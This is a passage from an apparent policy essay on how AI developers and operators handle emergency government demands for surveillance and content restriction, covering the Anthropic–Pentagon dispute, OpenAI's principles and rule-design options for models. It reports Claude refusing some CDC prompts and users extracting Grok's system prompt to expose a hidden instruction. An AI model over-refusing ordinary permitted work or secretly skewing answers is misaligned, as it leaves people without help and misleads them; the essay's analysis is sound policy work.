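A list of flagged users can still be useful when only 8% of them are infected. Finding one case would take about 1,000 tests if people were tested at random, but about 12 if the flagged users were tested. Only about 6% of the people warned by the English and Welsh tracing app later reported a positive test, yet the app prevented a great many infections. Its warnings helped because they went to the person concerned, who could take a test and carry on as normal if it was negative.

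The harm a flag does depends on how it is used. If the assistant offers the user a free test, a false flag wastes a test and causes some worry. If the ministry orders every flagged user to stay at home, it confines 11 healthy people for each infected one. If the police, an employer or an immigration office get the list of flagged users, the harm to someone on it can outlast the epidemic.

Flags can also be useful as totals, without names. In a district with 50,000 users, the classifier would flag about 545 people at the usual infection rate, nearly all of them healthy. If an outbreak infected 2% of the district, the total would rise to about 1,390, and the ministry would know where to send doctors and testing vans. Nationally, the signal is much weaker, because doubling infections from 5,000 to 10,000 would raise the total by only about 8%.

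A search for terrorists produces a much larger share of false alarms than a search for a common disease, because terrorists are much rarer. Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 1,000 plotters, and the government has a classifier as good as the one above. It would flag 900 plotters and about 3 million other people, so roughly one flagged person in 3,300 would be a plotter. No government has published error rates for a system of this kind, but the United States tried something similar after the September 11 attacks.

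### The telephone companies after September 11

Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order. The NSA also began collecting domestic call records in bulk. The president bypassed the court that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 had set up to approve such surveillance in secret. Bush had declared a national emergency on 14 September, but the government's later legal defence rested on the president's constitutional powers and on Congress's authorisation to use military force.

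The NSA needed help from the companies that owned the networks. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that the company had installed equipment in San Francisco that copied internet traffic and sent it to a locked room. In May that year, USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA the call records of tens of millions of people. Verizon and BellSouth denied it, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had taken part.

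A fourth company, Qwest, reportedly refused. Its chief executive at the time, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process and declined when he learned that it did not, according to his lawyer. This account comes from an interested party. Nacchio was later convicted of insider trading and claimed, but never proved in court, that the government had withheld contracts from Qwest in retaliation. Still, Qwest's lawyers could have reached the same answer by asking which law authorized the request.

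American wiretap law already protected a company that held a court order or the attorney general's written certification that no warrant was needed. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that the other companies had received regular letters stating that the president had authorised the activities and, with one exception, that the attorney general had found them lawful. The exception came in March 2004, when the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve the programme. For several weeks, the companies had only the assurance of the president's own lawyer that it was lawful. A careful lawyer at one of the companies could have noticed the change and asked about it.

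Customers brought dozens of lawsuits after newspapers exposed the programme. In July 2008 Congress told judges to dismiss the suits if the attorney general certified that a company had acted on such written assurances. A federal judge dismissed most of the cases in 2009. The Senate committee argued that the companies had acted in good faith during a crisis and that, if lawsuits ruined them, others would hesitate to help in the next crisis. That concern is reasonable, but the immunity also ended most of the cases in which judges might have ruled on the surveillance itself, and it left the companies that helped better off than the one that reportedly asked for a warrant.

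An AI company cannot count on the same immunity. Congress granted it seven years after the attacks and could easily have voted against it. It is also unclear how much the surveillance improved safety. The inspectors general of five agencies reported in 2009 that most leads the FBI received from the programme were unconnected to terrorism, although many agents thought the leads were worth pursuing because one might prove useful. Both findings fit the arithmetic for a search in which almost everyone is innocent.

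### Anthropic and the Department of War

A government that already holds messages, camera footage or purchase records may want a company's model rather than its data, because the model can go through those records faster than human analysts. A developer can therefore contribute to mass surveillance without disclosing anything about its own users. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, was about how the military could use Claude, and the government did not ask for the records of Anthropic's users.

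Anthropic had been supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that he would otherwise label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists what happened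 at the meeting among the undisputed facts.

It is uncertain whether that Act would have allowed this. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written the day after the meeting, argued that it depended on what the government demanded and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". Making a company sell an existing product without a contract term is probably easier to justify than making it retrain the product. The government never tested this because, according to Lawfare, it had apparently dropped the idea by the end of that week. The California judge, Rita Lin, later observed that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger to national security.

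Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes.

On 25 September 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The decision depended on a 2018 procurement law, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to surveil, deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and saboteurs in mind.

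Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the definition requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Anthropic replied that it could not switch Claude off remotely. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department could not keep using an old one forever.

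The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public views on AI regulation. The department had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, but the judges held that the need for speed justified hearing the company afterwards.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the same definition as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because it lists "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, sides with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

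In California, Judge Lin had reached the opposite result on 27 August under the other statute, which defines the risk more narrowly. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic. The two courts also viewed the facts differently. Lin stressed that the surveillance limit was purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the department used Claude. The Washington majority gave more weight to what Anthropic might train into later versions.

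The government's worry about refusals had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone there thought the refusals were malicious. But such a problem would be more serious if disease specialists discovered it during an epidemic.

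On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

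For now, a developer that sells to the American government can lose that business, along with government contractors' use of its product on government work, if it refuses to permit a surveillance use. The ruling does not require any company to monitor its own users. It poses little direct risk to an operator with no government contracts, but the developer whose product the operator uses may have a great deal to lose, and a ministry that meets resistance from the operator can pressure the developer.

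### OpenAI's limit on mass domestic surveillance

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Department of War bans the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In July, OpenAI published principles that apply to this and other security work, introduced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The principles govern what public agencies may do with OpenAI's tools, and a separate policy on government requests covers demands for its users' data.

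In the principles, OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance as a government's use of AI on people within its jurisdiction in any of these ways:

- "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring";
- inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to those people's disadvantage;
- retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights;
- fabricating or manipulating evidence.

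The first item covers monitoring that is unauthorized or unconstrained, so legal authority alone isn't enough to permit it. An emergency decree can authorise monitoring in a single sentence, by telling health apps to report suspected infections to the ministry. If the decree sets no end date, no limit on who sees the reports and no duty to delete them, the monitoring is still unconstrained, and OpenAI's definition rules it out. If OpenAI had written "unauthorized and unconstrained", a government could have avoided the prohibition just by issuing a decree.

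OpenAI does not say how much constraint is enough. A ministry could add a renewable 90-day limit and call the programme constrained. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI expects government use of AI to have a basis in law, protections for people's rights and liberties, and democratic oversight. If "unconstrained" means lacking these safeguards, a renewable time limit would be far from enough. OpenAI should say so in the definition, since a negotiator under pressure will look there first.

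The definition also contains no measure of "mass". Read literally, it covers unauthorised monitoring of one person but not a scan of an entire population that a parliament has approved with reasonable limits. One reason to draft it this way is that authorities can abuse surveillance of a few dozen journalists as badly as surveillance of millions. But the number of false flags depends on how many innocent people a system covers, and OpenAI's test leaves that out. A requirement to estimate how many people would be wrongly flagged, and what would happen to them, would correct this omission.

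The second item covers part of the ministry's plan, because the classifier would infer a sensitive trait, infection, about identifiable people. Nobody would be worse off if the ministry used the flags to offer tests, but users would certainly consider being confined a disadvantage, though the ministry would call it protecting their families. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes decisions more clearly applies. It forbids systems that automatically trigger decisions about a person's liberty, so an isolation order issued because of a flag, without human judgment, would break it.

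Like Anthropic, OpenAI may have trouble knowing whether a customer keeps to the limits. It accepts in its principles that its view of what an agency does in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". It wants government oversight officials to have access instead, with audit logs and tools for detecting misuse where the risk warrants them. This could work well with an independent inspector, but in an emergency the inspector may be new, short of staff or answerable to the ministry that runs the programme.

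### Who should draw the line

Many people think companies should not set these limits. Voters can remove a government that spies too much or protects them too little, but not the head of an AI company. Officials may also know things about a threat that they cannot share with a supplier. If every supplier could set its own conditions, a country's security would depend on the private convictions of a few executives, who might refuse for worse reasons than concern for privacy.

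Several parties to the Anthropic dispute argued along these lines. The America First Policy Institute told the Washington court that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold its technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, likewise said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, Fox News reported. OpenAI agrees in part, writing that governments should decide on protective uses that intrude on privacy, as long as they are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law.

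The first reply is that a government can demand something the law does not allow, so a minister's letter is weak evidence of a democratic decision. Congress passed a law on national security wiretaps in 1978, and the executive secretly bypassed it after September 11. A telephone company that insisted on a court order would have been upholding the decision of elected representatives. The Canadian banks were in a similar position in 2022, when ministers used powers that the courts later found Parliament had not given them in those circumstances.

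Amodei argues that legislators have not yet made the relevant choice. In emails to the department, he wrote that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible "that existing law was not written to address". Legislators wrote much of the older law on the assumption that surveillance was expensive. An agency might lawfully have obtained millions of messages but lacked the staff to read them, so there was no need to forbid reading them all. If a model can do that overnight, "all lawful uses" allows far more than those legislators could have expected.

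Another reply is that declining to sell something is not a veto. Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers, and Amodei offered to help it move to one. This reply is persuasive as long as other suppliers exist. If the three or four best developers all refused, together they would decide what the government could do, and the complaint about unelected executives would be much harder to answer.

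The case for leaving the decision to elected governments is strongest when a legislature has debated a particular kind of monitoring, set limits on it and left the courts able to review it. A company that disliked such a law could campaign against it or challenge it, but should otherwise obey it or stop offering the product there. This argument is weakest when an official asks a company to build something that no law mentions, because the company has no democratic decision to defer to and, by agreeing, would help decide the matter without the legislature. OpenAI and Anthropic may agree more on this than their contracts suggest, since OpenAI supports legislation on domestic surveillance and other high-risk security uses.

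In the invented epidemic, the operator should therefore not build the reporting system the ministry asks for in its second demand if the letter cites only the declaration. It can immediately offer a test to any user whose conversation suggests the infection and send the ministry daily totals by district, since neither requires names. It should also send the ministry the arithmetic showing that 11 out of 12 people on the list would be healthy, because an official who expects a list of patients may not realise this.

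If the ministry still wants names, perhaps because too few people are taking the tests, the operator should ask for a published law or order that expressly covers continuing monitoring. It should have an end date, keep the reports from the police, require deletion, and let an independent body check the error rates and stop the programme if they are too high. It should also forbid confining anyone because of a flag alone.

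If the ministry obtains such an order and the courts let it stand, the operator will have to comply or withdraw the app. Before the reporting starts, the operator should tell users plainly that the assistant will report suspected infections to the ministry. Some users will then stop mentioning fevers, and the ministry should account for that when it decides whether collecting the names is worthwhile.

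## Answering a demand to restrict or change the assistant's answers

The health ministry's third demand is that the assistant stop discussing a treatment the ministry has not approved. This involves no user data, but it would affect anyone who asks about the drug. A bad answer could hurt someone the same day, and so could withholding an answer from a user who has already swallowed the drug and wants to know which symptoms are dangerous.

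### Four measures a government may seek

An official who wants a drug "off the app" could be asking the company to block the topic, add an official notice to answers, change the assistant's claims about the drug, or switch off the service. The company should find out which the official means before arguing about any of them.

| Measure | What the user can notice | How easily the company can reverse it |
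|---|---|---|
| Blocking a topic | A refusal, or only a vaguer answer if the assistant doesn't admit to the block | In minutes, if the company used a filter or a standing instruction |
| Adding an official notice | The notice, beside an otherwise unchanged answer | In minutes |
| Changing what the assistant asserts | Usually nothing | In minutes for an instruction, but perhaps weeks for a retrained model |
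| Switching off the service | That the assistant has gone | Quickly, but users get no help in the meantime |

The last column covers only the software. Someone who reads in March that a drug is useless may still believe it in June, after the company has deleted the instruction. Retraining is worse because it can also change the model's answers about similar drugs, and it affects every product that uses the new version, including those in other countries.

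Switching off the service is drastic but hard to hide. When OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks in 2023, after an urgent order that Italy's data protection authority issued in March, those users could see that ChatGPT was gone and look elsewhere, which they would have had no reason to do if the company had quietly changed an answer.

### Emergency powers over online content

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and two of its articles deal with crises. Article 36, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, lets the European Commission require very large services to assess whether they contribute significantly to a serious threat, and to apply proportionate measures if they do. The Act's preamble, which Hannes Snellman also reproduces, mentions pandemics as a possible cause of such a crisis.

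The Commission can act only if a board of national regulators recommends it, and must publish its decision. The measures can last three months and be extended by up to three more. The company chooses the measures, so Article 36 does not let the Commission dictate an assistant's wording.

Article 48 provides for voluntary crisis protocols, which companies help to draw up and test in advance, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A protocol can include prominently displaying official information about the crisis, which in an assistant would be an official notice.

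Article 36 will soon apply to at least one assistant. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must meet the category's stricter duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web.

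In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to stay open until the Commission's supervision begins. One is presumably how a crisis decision would apply to an answer the model writes without searching. The health app in the invented epidemic, with 5 million users, would be far too small for Article 36, and a national ministry could not invoke the article.

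In ARTICLE 19's *EU*, the free-expression group and others objected to the crisis mechanism when the Commission proposed it during closed-door negotiations over the Act. In *Online Crisis Protocols*, ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asks the Commission to clarify whether a crisis under the Act is a "state of emergency" in human rights law. ISD also recommends a fast channel through which civil-society groups can report wrongful removals to platforms. An AI company could open a similar channel for doctors and poison centres, who would probably be among the first to notice that an assistant had stopped answering a legitimate question.

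British ministers have a much weaker power under the Online Safety Act 2023. If they reasonably believe there is a threat to public health, public safety or national security, they can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to make companies publish a statement on what they are doing about it. They can also direct Ofcom to prioritise the threat in its media literacy work. Neither direction can force a company to remove anything. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share the chatbot's answers with one another, so an app that answers only from its model might fall outside it.

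India has the strongest power of the three. Section 69A of its Information Technology Act lets the government block online information, and Rule 9 of the 2009 blocking rules lets a senior official do so in an emergency without first hearing the company. A committee must then consider the case within 48 hours, and the official must lift the block if the final decision is against blocking. Disobeying an order is punishable by up to seven years in prison.

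It is unclear whether Section 69A applies to AI assistants. The section covers information "generated" on a computer, which describes an assistant's answer well, but it authorizes blocking public access, and a private reply to one user is arguably not public. Its grounds include national security and public order but not public health, so a health ministry would have to argue that a false claim about a cure threatens public order. The rules also require blocking requests to be kept confidential, which makes it harder for a company to tell users why an answer is missing.

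Formal orders seem rare so far, at least in Europe. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company received no orders from EU member states under the Act in 2025, either to act against illegal content or to provide information. That count excludes informal requests, such as those made by telephone or in meetings.

### Pressure without an order

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials spent much of 2021 urging social media companies to act against false claims about vaccines. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describes how White House staff questioned Facebook closely about its policies and pushed it to suppress certain content. One official, unhappy with the company's answers, wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility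 of changing antitrust law and the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

In more ordinary contacts, Facebook approached the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in early 2020 for reliable information to post, and platforms often asked the agency to check particular claims. A health agency knows things that a technology company doesn't, so a company that ignored it would give worse answers.

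Two states and five social media users sued, alleging censorship. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they could not show that officials were likely to cause future restrictions on their posts. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. Platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before the officials got involved. Facebook was deleting posts about false "cures" as early as January 2020, and platforms told the White House several times that a post it had flagged broke none of their rules.

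The ruling therefore doesn't make informal pressure lawful. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the same court had unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech.

The reasoning on standing could make it hard for users of AI assistants to challenge government pressure on a company. The plaintiffs also claimed a "right to listen" to other people's posts, and the Court rejected this as far too broad. If an official persuades an AI company to drop a subject, no outside author has lost a post, and the people affected are mostly readers. They could argue that they have a closer connection with answers to their own questions than with a stranger's posts, but they might well lose, and they might never find out about the change. If the company gives in quietly, there may be no other realistic chance of a challenge.

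The lawsuit ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the decree bars the surgeon general, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish social media companies unless they suppress protected speech. The agencies may still give companies information and say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they attach no threat.

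The decree names five platforms and no AI company. Particle.news' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that it lasts ten years and protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the two states. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* dismisses it as a win that the Trump administration manufactured after a clear loss in court. This criticism is a fair reason not to treat the decree as proof that the earlier officials broke the law, but the decree's distinction between information and threats is still useful for a company to apply.

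A second case shows that a court victory may restore little. In 2025 federal officials demanded that Facebook disable a Chicago group that reported sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents, and that Apple remove Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations. Both companies complied. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* reports that the creators sued in February 2026, and that in April Judge Jorge Alonso found they were likely to win because officials had demanded the removals and hinted at prosecution. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* barred officials from taking any "formal or informal" action to pressure Facebook into suppressing the group.

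The government agreed on 12 November 2026 to make the ban permanent, according to *VICTORY* by FIRE, the free-speech group that brought the case. The November order therefore rests on an agreement, and no higher court has reviewed the judge's reasoning. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), pointed out in April that the judge could not make Facebook or Apple restore anything, because what they carry is their own editorial choice. By then the government had kept both tools offline for months.

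The better-known alert app, ICEBlock, is the subject of a separate lawsuit. The attorney general demanded its removal in October 2025 and Apple complied, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Sellers (2026), in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*, reports that the company cites safety concerns, including some that the administration raised, after a shooting at an ICE office in Dallas left two detainees dead. Apple may have been worried about safety, but when a company complies with a government demand that isn't backed by a court order, outsiders can't tell whether officials persuaded or frightened it, and its own staff may not be sure either.

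If an AI company is unsure whether an official's message is an order, it can ask the official in writing whether it is one and under which law. If it isn't an order, the company should check the official's information as it would check a hospital's, and consider whether it would make the same change if a hospital had suggested it. If not, the company is responding to the threat of punishment. It should also record every such contact, including calls that led to no change, so that a later reviewer can see any pattern.

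### What OpenAI requires and what it promises

OpenAI asks governments to send requests to remove or restrict content in writing, from an official government email address, with a clear explanation of the legal basis. It then considers whether the content breaks its own rules, whether the legal basis is sound, and how the demand would affect users' human rights. This part of the policy has no emergency exception, so urgent requests get the same assessment. That is sensible, because a company can add a notice to its assistant's answers within minutes while it examines a request to restrict or change them further.

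The policy is weaker on telling users about content restrictions. OpenAI normally notifies users before disclosing their data to a government, but it only reserves the right to notify them when a government wants content restricted. It should promise to notify them, and it should require officials to state an end date for the restriction, which the policy doesn't do.

OpenAI has separately promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A system message contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first question. Under this commitment, OpenAI could not comply if a ministry asked it to insert a line telling ChatGPT to call a promising drug worthless, even in an emergency.

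The commitment does not cover an operator that builds a health app on OpenAI's model, and it mentions system messages but not training or a separate filter that edits answers. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so that any change of factual stance stays "transparent and legible". That works when the user gives the instruction, but when an operator gives it, the user sees only the answer.

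### Open restrictions and silent changes

A user who reads that an app can't discuss a drug can ask a pharmacist, search the web or complain to a member of parliament. Journalists can ask the ministry why it wanted the restriction. This gives people a way to find out if the ministry was wrong.

A silent change to an assistant's answers can mislead users even when every sentence is true. Suppose a user asks which treatments researchers are testing, and the assistant lists four but leaves out a fifth because it was instructed to. The user will conclude that there are only four, so the assistant has to add that the list is incomplete.

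Silent changes are also hard to find. In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal its system message and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. Users caught this change because the model could repeat the instruction, but if xAI had trained the same behavior into the model, there would have been no instruction to find.

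The best argument for silence is that a notice may advertise the drug. Some people will take an official restriction as proof that the drug works, and a frightened person may then buy it from a stranger. This risk is probably small, because only people who ask about the drug see the notice, and they have already heard of it. Neutral wording can reduce the risk further.

### Dangerous cures and officials' mistakes

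False medical claims can kill people, as in early 2020, when hundreds of Iranians died after drinking methanol, many of whom believed that alcohol protected against the coronavirus. The case for restricting an assistant's medical advice is stronger than the case for removing social media posts. An assistant may be talking to someone who is deciding what to swallow, and unlike a post, it can specify a dose and answer the person's doubts one by one.

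Health authorities also make mistakes, especially early in an epidemic. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced as a "fact" that COVID-19 was not airborne, but later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. An assistant ordered to repeat the first statement would have given people a reason to neglect ventilation. In 2021 Facebook spent several months removing claims that the virus was man-made, then stopped because investigators were still looking into its origin.

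Official views on treatments changed just as quickly. The US drug regulator authorised emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation in June, when it no longer thought the drug was likely to work. The World Health Organization had advised against routine use of steroids outside trials, but in a large British trial that June, the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial found no benefit for patients who didn't need oxygen, so telling someone at home with a cough that the drug saves lives would have been bad advice.

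A rough calculation shows how the balance can shift. Suppose that if a drug is useless, taking it at home kills 2 people in every 1,000, and that if it works, it saves 10 in every 1,000 after allowing for side effects. If q is the probability that it works, recommending it to 1,000 people saves this many lives on average:

10q − 2(1 − q)

Recommending the drug saves lives on balance only if q, the probability that it works, is above one in six. Most candidate drugs fail, so a recommendation early in an outbreak would probably kill more people than it saved. If a good trial then raises q to 90%, the same recommendation would save almost nine people in every 1,000, and those people would die if a restriction that nobody had reviewed still blocked it.

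It is easy to defend a ban on recommending an untested drug or giving doses for home use, but much harder to defend a ban on reporting trial results, because patients and doctors learn from those results that the odds of a drug helping have changed.

### The ministry's third demand

Before the ministry proves that it has any legal power, the operator can add the ministry's advice to every answer about the drug, tell the assistant not to recommend the drug or give doses, and direct anyone who has taken it to a poison centre. A careful health app should take these steps anyway with an untested drug, and they address the ministry's worry that patients are hurting themselves.

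The operator should ask the ministry which answers it objects to, which legal provision it relies on and when the restriction will end. It should not ban the whole subject based on the letter alone, because a total ban would stop the assistant from explaining the signs of an overdose or warning a heart patient about a dangerous drug interaction.

If the ministry then produces a valid order against discussing the drug's effectiveness or use, the operator should comply openly, and ask for an exception for poisonings if the order lacks one. A user who asks whether the drug works could get this reply:

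> The health ministry has not approved this drug for the new infection and advises people not to take it. A ministry order in force until 30 June stops this app from discussing whether the drug works or how to use it, so I have left that out. If you have already taken some and feel faint, confused or short of breath, call an ambulance now. A doctor or pharmacist can discuss the drug with you, and I can help you prepare questions for them.

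In this reply, the assistant gives the official guidance as the ministry's view, which is accurate whether or not the ministry is right about the drug. The assistant also tells the user what is missing and where to find it. It doesn't claim that there is no evidence for the drug, which might be false, or that it has no information about the drug, which would certainly be false.

The ministry may want the assistant to say that the drug doesn't work. The operator can offer to write "the ministry says that the drug does not work" instead, which is true. If the ministry insists on the claim without the attribution and the evidence contradicts it, the operator should refuse and challenge the order. If the challenge fails, the operator should switch off answers about treatments and tell users that it has done so. An order might also forbid the operator to mention the order. The assistant can then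 say that it can't discuss the drug in this app, without inventing a reason, while the operator's lawyers challenge the secrecy requirement.

The developer, which received a copy of the letter, should refer the ministry to the operator and not change the model. The operator's instruction affects one app in one country. The operator can set it to expire on the same day as the order, so the restriction ends unless the ministry renews the order.

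## Writing the rules for the model itself

Lawyers and reviewers can answer a ministry's letter, but they are not present in the assistant's conversations. If the operator of the health app gives in to pressure, it may add a line to the assistant's standing instructions, such as "tag every conversation that mentions the banned protest, and don't tell the user". The model then receives this instruction in thousands of conversations an hour and cannot consult anyone about it. Its response depends on what the developer decided beforehand and on any rules the developer failed to write.

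A developer can build the model to do whatever is lawful, to judge for itself whether an authority is using its power legitimately, or to decline doubtful demands and leave the decision to accountable people.

### Doing whatever is lawful

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter make the fullest case for a legal standard in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They propose that developers design AI agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the person giving the orders wants them broken. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman" and worry most about governments using such agents. Fear of prison is one reason human officials refuse illegal orders, and because a model has no such fear, its developer has to build the refusal in.

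Requiring the assistant to follow the law would have helped in Mainz, where an assistant running the health department's software would have refused to simulate an infection for the police. Legislatures and courts, rather than a company's executives, also set the standard, and voters can change it.

Its weakness in an emergency is that the government can also change the law. A decree could legalise the secret tagging of protesters overnight. The model may also lack current information about the law, because its training ended months before a minister signed the latest regulation. Even judges can disagree about whether an emergency measure is valid, as they did over Canada's 2022 declaration.

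O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that a model should, at a minimum, refuse unlawful orders. Such a model does not have to obey every lawful order, just as a shop assistant who won't steal for the boss may also decline to spy on customers. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" went much further, because it treated legality as enough to make a use acceptable.

### Judging legitimacy

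People who abuse power have usually needed many others to cooperate. Askell and colleagues point out that soldiers, officials and ordinary employees can stop an illegitimate seizure of power by refusing to take part, and they worry that replacing these people with AI would remove that check. They want Claude to refuse to take part, as some of those people would have.

A rough calculation shows how much could be lost by replacing clerks with a model. Suppose a ministry needs 500 clerks to compile a list of protesters, and each clerk independently has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If 500 copies of one model do the work, the chance is closer to 1%, because the copies share the same training and will mostly behave alike. Real clerks are not independent, since they fear the same minister, so 99% is too high,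 but the difference would still be large.

Models sometimes refuse people who work for a state. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. A covert smear campaign is objectionable whoever runs it, so the model could refuse without judging whether the government was legitimate. A health ministry's request for fever reports is much harder to judge.

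Copies of a model tend to make the same decision, which makes its mistakes dangerous as well as its consent. If the model wrongly decides that a genuine quarantine order is a power grab, every copy refuses at once. The model has only the text it is given, so a skilled liar can make a bad order look justified or a good one look sinister. OpenAI also objects that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

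### Declining and referring

A model that declines and refers leaves the doubtful act undone, says so, and points to someone who can take responsibility for the decision. It doesn't try to settle whether the government is right, which suits its limited ability to check. A legal office can phone the ministry, read the official gazette and go to court, but the assistant can't do any of these during a chat with a user. Declining is also easy to reverse, because if the order proves valid, the operator can rewrite the instruction or have its staff extract the data.

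The design fails if nobody handles the referral, because referring a request to the legal office then amounts to refusing it. The design may also send the question back to an operator that has already given in, although an employee would then have to do the reporting by some other means, knowing that the model had declined. Delay can also kill people in an epidemic. Askell and colleagues insist that being unhelpful is never trivially safe, and a model that declined every request mentioning a ministry would be useless to the health agencies that need it most.

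Declining and referring is the best of the three options if the developer confines it to a few acts, chiefly reporting people to the authorities and screening their conversations. It should build on the legal minimum that O'Keefe and his co-authors propose, and the model should refuse a very short list of acts even if the law permits them. For almost everything else, such as drafting a ministry's leaflet or planning its vaccine deliveries, the model should just help.

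These few acts call for a rule, even from a developer that generally prefers judgment, as Anthropic does, partly because training a model on a narrow, unexplained rule can have broad effects on its character. Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules make most sense when errors would do severe harm, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Secret reporting meets all three conditions. A wrong report can put someone in prison, the model can't verify the reasons given for the instruction, and an official who knows that the model can be persuaded will keep trying.

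### What Claude's constitution protects after a decree

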